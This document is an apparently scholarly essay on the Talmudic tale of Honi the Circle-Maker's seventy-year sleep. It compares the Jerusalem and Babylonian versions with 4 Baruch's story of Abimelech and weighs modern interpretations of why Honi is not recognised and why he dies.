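Searches for the tale also turn up nothing in connection with Wallach's book *Longpath*, *The Good Ancestor* by the philosopher Roman Krznaric, or Jewish writing on effective altruism, the movement for directing resources to where they do the most good. Krznaric wants people to think across generations, according to *Living for the long term* (Russell-Walling, 2021). The searches could easily miss a passing mention inside a book, so they show only that the tale isn't a standard reference for these writers.

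Reconstructing Judaism's study outline *Eco-Judaism* (2016) comes closest to a longtermist use of the story. One line lists "Honi & the carob-planter" under the heading "Intergenerational Justice: Thinking on a Divine Time-Scale". The outline is about environmentalism, not longtermism, and seventy years is short on that scale.

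## Why nobody recognises Honi when he returns

The Jerusalem Talmud (Taanit 3:9, numbered 3:10 in some editions) has a happier version of the ending that most retellings drop. In it, Honi goes out to his workers on a hillside shortly before the Babylonians destroy the First Temple. It starts to rain, so he goes into a cave and falls asleep. While he sleeps for seventy years, the Temple falls and the returning exiles rebuild it. When he comes out, olive trees are growing where the vineyards were, and grain where the olive trees were.

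Honi asks the local people what is new in the world. They ask whether he really doesn't know, and then who he is. He says he is Honi the Circle-Maker. They say they have heard that the Temple court used to fill with light when Honi walked in. He goes to the court, it fills with light, and he recites Psalm 126:1 about himself.

The story begins with a remark that one Honi the Circle-Maker was the grandson of another, and readers disagree about which of them slept. Sefaria's *The Rainmaker Family (Choni HaMe'aggel)* identifies the sleeper as the grandfather of the Honi who prayed for rain, but Herzer (2005), in *4 Baruch (Paraleipomena Jeremiou)*, identifies him as the grandson. Neither reading works as history, because the First Temple fell about five hundred years before the rainmaker's time.

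The storyteller seems to have cared more about the Temple than about the family tree. *Past continuous* (2020), also by Simon-Shoshan, traces the tale to three older traditions. These are the poet Ben Sira's portrait of the high priest Simon, which compares him to the sun shining on the Temple; the recovery of the altar fire under Nehemiah, in 2 Maccabees; and a decades-long nap in 4 Baruch, a Jewish work about the fall of Jerusalem. Simon-Shoshan thinks the rabbis combined these into a story about the continuity of Jewish life since biblical times. If so, the light identifies the man as Honi and shows that the new Temple is as holy as the old one.

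### Abimelech's figs

Allison, in *4 Baruch*, dates the ancient work of that name to the second century CE. Its sleeper is Abimelech, an Ethiopian who once pulled the prophet Jeremiah out of a muddy pit. In *English Translation of the Longer and Shorter Versions of the Paraleipomena Jeremiou* (Kraft, Purintun and Newby, 1987), Jeremiah asks God to spare Abimelech the sight of Jerusalem's destruction. The next morning Jeremiah sends him to fetch figs for the sick. Abimelech rests under a tree with his head on the basket and sleeps for sixty-six years.

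Abimelech wakes with a heavy head and wants a little more sleep. In Jerusalem he can't find his house or his family, so he decides he has come to the wrong city and leaves. Outside he recognises the landmarks and goes back in. When an old man tells him that the people are captives in Babylon, Abimelech replies that he would laugh at him if the old man were younger. As evidence, he uncovers the figs, which are still dripping with sap. The old man believes him and points out that figs are not in season. An angel then takes Abimelech to Jeremiah's secretary, Baruch, and the two men weep and kiss each other.

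Herzer counts seven features that Abimelech's story in 4 Baruch shares with the Jerusalem Talmud's version of Honi's story, including the mountain, the changed surroundings and the conversation about what has happened. The Babylonian Talmud's version shares only two, the long sleep and the link to the psalm. Herzer thinks 4 Baruch took up the rabbinic tradition, though not from a written text, whereas *Past continuous* says the rabbis drew on Abimelech's story. The second view fits the dates better, since 4 Baruch is older than the Jerusalem Talmud, but people may have told Honi's story long before anyone wrote it down.

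Other long sleepers include the Greek sage Epimenides and the Seven Sleepers of Christian legend. Epimenides wakes after fifty-seven years in a cave and learns the truth from his younger brother, now an old man. Herzer and Allison both connect the story of the Seven Sleepers with Abimelech's.

### Light in the Temple and in the study house

| | 4 Baruch | Jerusalem Talmud | Babylonian Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|
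| Length of sleep | 66 years | 70 years | 70 years |
| Old acquaintance still alive | Baruch | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Evidence the sleeper offers | Fresh figs | Light in the Temple court | None |
| Place of Psalm 126:1 | Probably in the background | Honi's last words | Honi's worry at the start |
| Outcome | Abimelech rejoins Baruch | Honi lights up the court | Honi prays for mercy and dies |

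In both Talmuds, Honi hears people repeat what they know about him. In the Jerusalem version, they mention the light, and he goes to the Temple and produces it. In the Babylonian version, scholars mention his skill at resolving difficulties, and he answers, "I am he," without demonstrating that skill.

The two remarks are closer in Aramaic than in English because *minhara*, the word for the court's lighting up, shares a root with *nehiran*, the scholars' word for the clarity of their traditions. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Aggadot of the Elderly Planters (Part I)* observes that real light in the Temple has become a figure of speech in the study house.

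Replacing the courtyard light with skill at resolving difficulties leaves Honi without proof of who he is. Anyone can see the courtyard light up, and local people associate that light with him alone, but many scholars are good at resolving difficulties.

### Being Honi and proving it

Honi's return raises three separate questions: whether the man who wakes is Honi, whether he can prove it, and whether others treat him as Honi.

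The man who wakes is Honi, and the household and the scholars are wrong to doubt it. The narrator follows the same man from his meal by the road to the study house, and Honi remembers his name, his son and where he used to live. Nobody in the tale wonders whether a person could still be himself after such a sleep.

Honi's household is wrong to doubt him, but has good reason to. A man who was already a father when he disappeared would now be about ninety at the youngest. The storyteller doesn't say whether Honi aged in his sleep. If he didn't, he may look no older than his own grandson.

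A later Hebrew note, quoted in Sefaria's sheet on Honi's death, suggests that his grandson also disbelieved him because of a false rumour. The note starts from a report that Honi died in the wars of the Hasmoneans, the family that ruled Judea. It suggests that, because Honi had been missing for seventy years, people said he had died in the civil war. This is a sensible guess, but the Talmud does not mention any rumour.

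The scholars in the study house have just recalled how Honi used to resolve their difficulties, so he could convince them by answering a hard question. Yet nobody asks him one, and the narrator doesn't say that he offers to answer one. The story is too short for that omission to show that he would have failed.

A brilliant answer would have shown that he was a fine scholar, but might not have proved that he was Honi. In Sefaria's English translation, the scholars praise a colleague whose rulings are as clear as those of Honi's time, while in other translations they praise the clarity of the traditions in general. Under either reading, the study house seems to have clear teaching without him.

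The narrator mentions the scholars' disbelief and their lack of respect separately. At home Honi meets only disbelief, and he goes on to the study house. There he meets both, and he prays to die. The scholars do respect Honi, since they measure their own learning against his, but they don't believe the man in front of them is Honi.

Translators differ on how to describe the honour that the scholars deny Honi. In Yeshivat Har Etzion's translation the scholars do not give him "the honor he sought", while in Feintuch's they do not treat him with "the respect he deserved". The Aramaic phrase usually refers to what is fitting, which favours Feintuch's version. That wording gives Honi a fair complaint against the scholars, while "sought" makes him look vain.

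### A punishment or a bad fit

Yona Fraenkel takes the harsher view of Honi. As Feintuch reports the argument, Honi is used to earning respect for his learning, so he can't understand a man who works without reward. He fails to value what one generation does for another, and a later generation fails to recognize him. The planter's grandson enjoys his grandfather's carobs, while Honi gets nothing from his grandson's generation. Fraenkel also hears a pun in the Aramaic between *mib'ei*, from the phrase about the respect Honi was due, and *ba'a*, the verb used when he seeks death.

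This reading explains why the tale has two grandsons, and it connects the planting scene to the ending. But the punishment doesn't fit the offence very well. Later scholars value what Honi left them and still talk about how he helped their predecessors, but they don't recognize him in person. Honi's offence is also slight, because he asks the planter a question and then says nothing. Seventy lost years and an early death would be a severe penalty for that, and the narrator never describes them as a punishment.

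Feintuch's objection comes from the surrounding stories. Honi has just worked hard to end a drought, and the tales that follow praise his grandchildren for their devotion to others. The narrator also introduces the sleeper as "that righteous man". This is good evidence that the redactors admired Honi, but it doesn't rule out criticism, since they also kept Shimon ben Shetach's rebuke of him in the rain story.

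Feintuch instead attributes Honi's failure to his reliance on miracles. Yeshivat Har Etzion's lecture, which is nearly identical to Feintuch's, applies this to the return. Scholars in the study house get results by hard work, and sometimes only a later generation benefits, so their work is rather like the carob planter's. Honi doesn't belong in the study house, but he fits easily into the Temple, where people expect miracles.

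His death fits this picture, because he prays for mercy and gets it straight away. The scholars' memories of him fit it less well, because they describe a man who used to come into the study house and resolve any difficulty, and they don't mention miracles. He apparently belonged there before he fell asleep. The lecture suggests that the study house changed while he was away, but the scholars stress that their traditions are as clear as they were in his day.

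### "Seventy years like a dream!"

In *You can't go home again*, Simon-Shoshan argues that Honi's opening question was originally an exclamation of dread at his own mortality, "Seventy years like a dream!"

Much of the tale makes better sense if this is right. Seventy years is a human lifetime in Psalm 90:10, so Honi would be afraid of his life slipping past rather than puzzled by a simple figure of speech. He would have the same fear in mind when he asks the planter whether he expects to live another seventy years. His fear would then come true when he sits down to a meal and sleeps for seventy years.

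Feintuch's translation of the Oxford manuscript gives the proposal some support. Feintuch adds the words "Can one then spend" in brackets, so the manuscript itself has only "seventy years in a dream". The Hebrew letters for "in" (ב) and "like" (כ) look so similar that a copyist could easily have confused them. But when Honi wakes in this manuscript, he says that one can indeed spend seventy years in a dream. That sounds more like the answer to a puzzle, though a frightened man might say it on finding his fear justified.

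Simon-Shoshan also argues that the Babylonian storytellers deliberately reversed the Jerusalem version, in which a single holy man connects the old Temple with the new one. In the Babylonian tale, Jewish learning continues without the holy man, who dies alone. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the restored wording, since the contrast between the endings is plain in the printed text.

The Babylonian storytellers could have deliberately reversed the Jerusalem version only if they knew it or something like it. Herzer sees two significantly different traditions about Honi, and notes that Midrash Tehillim gives both, one after the other. The versions do differ, but they share a hero, a length of sleep, a verse and a remark about light at the same moment in the plot. That much overlap would be surprising if the traditions were independent, so a deliberate reversal is quite likely. It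 also explains why Honi is so lonely better than Fraenkel's reading of the story as a punishment.

### The death that Josephus reports

In Josephus's account, Honi, or Onias, dies violently in 65 BCE. Torah in Motion's *When Memory Becomes Reality* includes the passage in English. During a civil war between the brothers Hyrcanus and Aristobulus, Hyrcanus's supporters and an Arabian king besiege Aristobulus in the Temple. Onias is hiding because he expects a long war, but the besiegers bring him to their camp. His prayer once ended a drought, so they want him to curse Aristobulus.

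Onias refuses. When the crowd forces him to speak, he says that the besiegers are God's people and the besieged are God's priests, and asks God not to grant what either side prays for against the other. The men around him stone him to death. Josephus adds that God punished them with a storm that ruined the country's crops.

In *The Death of Honi the Circle Maker*, Ron (2017) argues that the Babylonian ending is a rabbinic version of this story, although the two look completely different. Ron compares the tale with others about saintly long sleepers and finds that it gives their usual plot a negative twist. Ron groups it with the story of Bar Kamtza, in which a host humiliates a guest and the quarrel ends in the destruction of Jerusalem. The rabbis told such stories to explain national tragedies. In a passage quoted on Sefaria, Ron notes that several of them are attributed to Rabbi Yohanan,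 who also tells the tale of Honi's sleep.

Only Ron's reading explains why anyone would turn a story with a happy ending into one about Honi's death. If people remembered that his fellow Jews had killed him, a triumphant return to the Temple might have seemed false. In both accounts, Honi disappears for a time, then suffers and dies among his own people after he reappears.

However, the details match poorly. The scholars don't harm Honi or want anything from him, whereas the crowd in Josephus knows who Onias is and wants to use his power. The Talmud's tale has no war, and no disaster follows Honi's death. Rabbi Yohanan's name is also weak evidence, because the Talmud attributes a great many sayings to him.

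Herzer suggests the opposite order to Ron's: the death from grief is the older tradition, and Josephus turned it into a martyrdom. But Josephus wrote in the first century, hundreds of years before the editors of the Babylonian Talmud, so Ron's order is easier to accept. The two deaths can't both be historical, because a man who prayed for rain in Shimon ben Shetach's lifetime had no time to sleep for seventy years before 65 BCE.

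### Companionship or death

Rava's comment at the end of the tale is an early interpretation of it as a story about loneliness. He is quoting a popular saying, so he is hardly ruling that people without friends should die.

As Rubenstein objects, though, Honi suffers more from a lack of honour than from a lack of friends. The proverb suits Job better, because in Bava Batra 16b the rabbis are discussing how his three friends, who lived far apart, all came to him after his disasters.

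The saying about companionship still suits a scholar better than Rubenstein's distinction between respect and company suggests. The Aramaic word for companionship, *havruta*, is now the usual name for a pair of people who study Talmud together. Kaye's *A Great Man Said That* cites a rabbinic prayer for entering the study house, in which a scholar hopes not to make a mistake in law and asks that "my colleagues rejoice in me". Respect and company are hard to separate there, because scholars won't argue with a man they don't take seriously.

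Job's friends do not recognise him either when they first see him from a distance (Job 2:12). They weep, sit on the ground with him and stay for seven days and nights. The scholars could have invited the stranger to sit with them and asked him a hard question without first deciding whether he was Honi.
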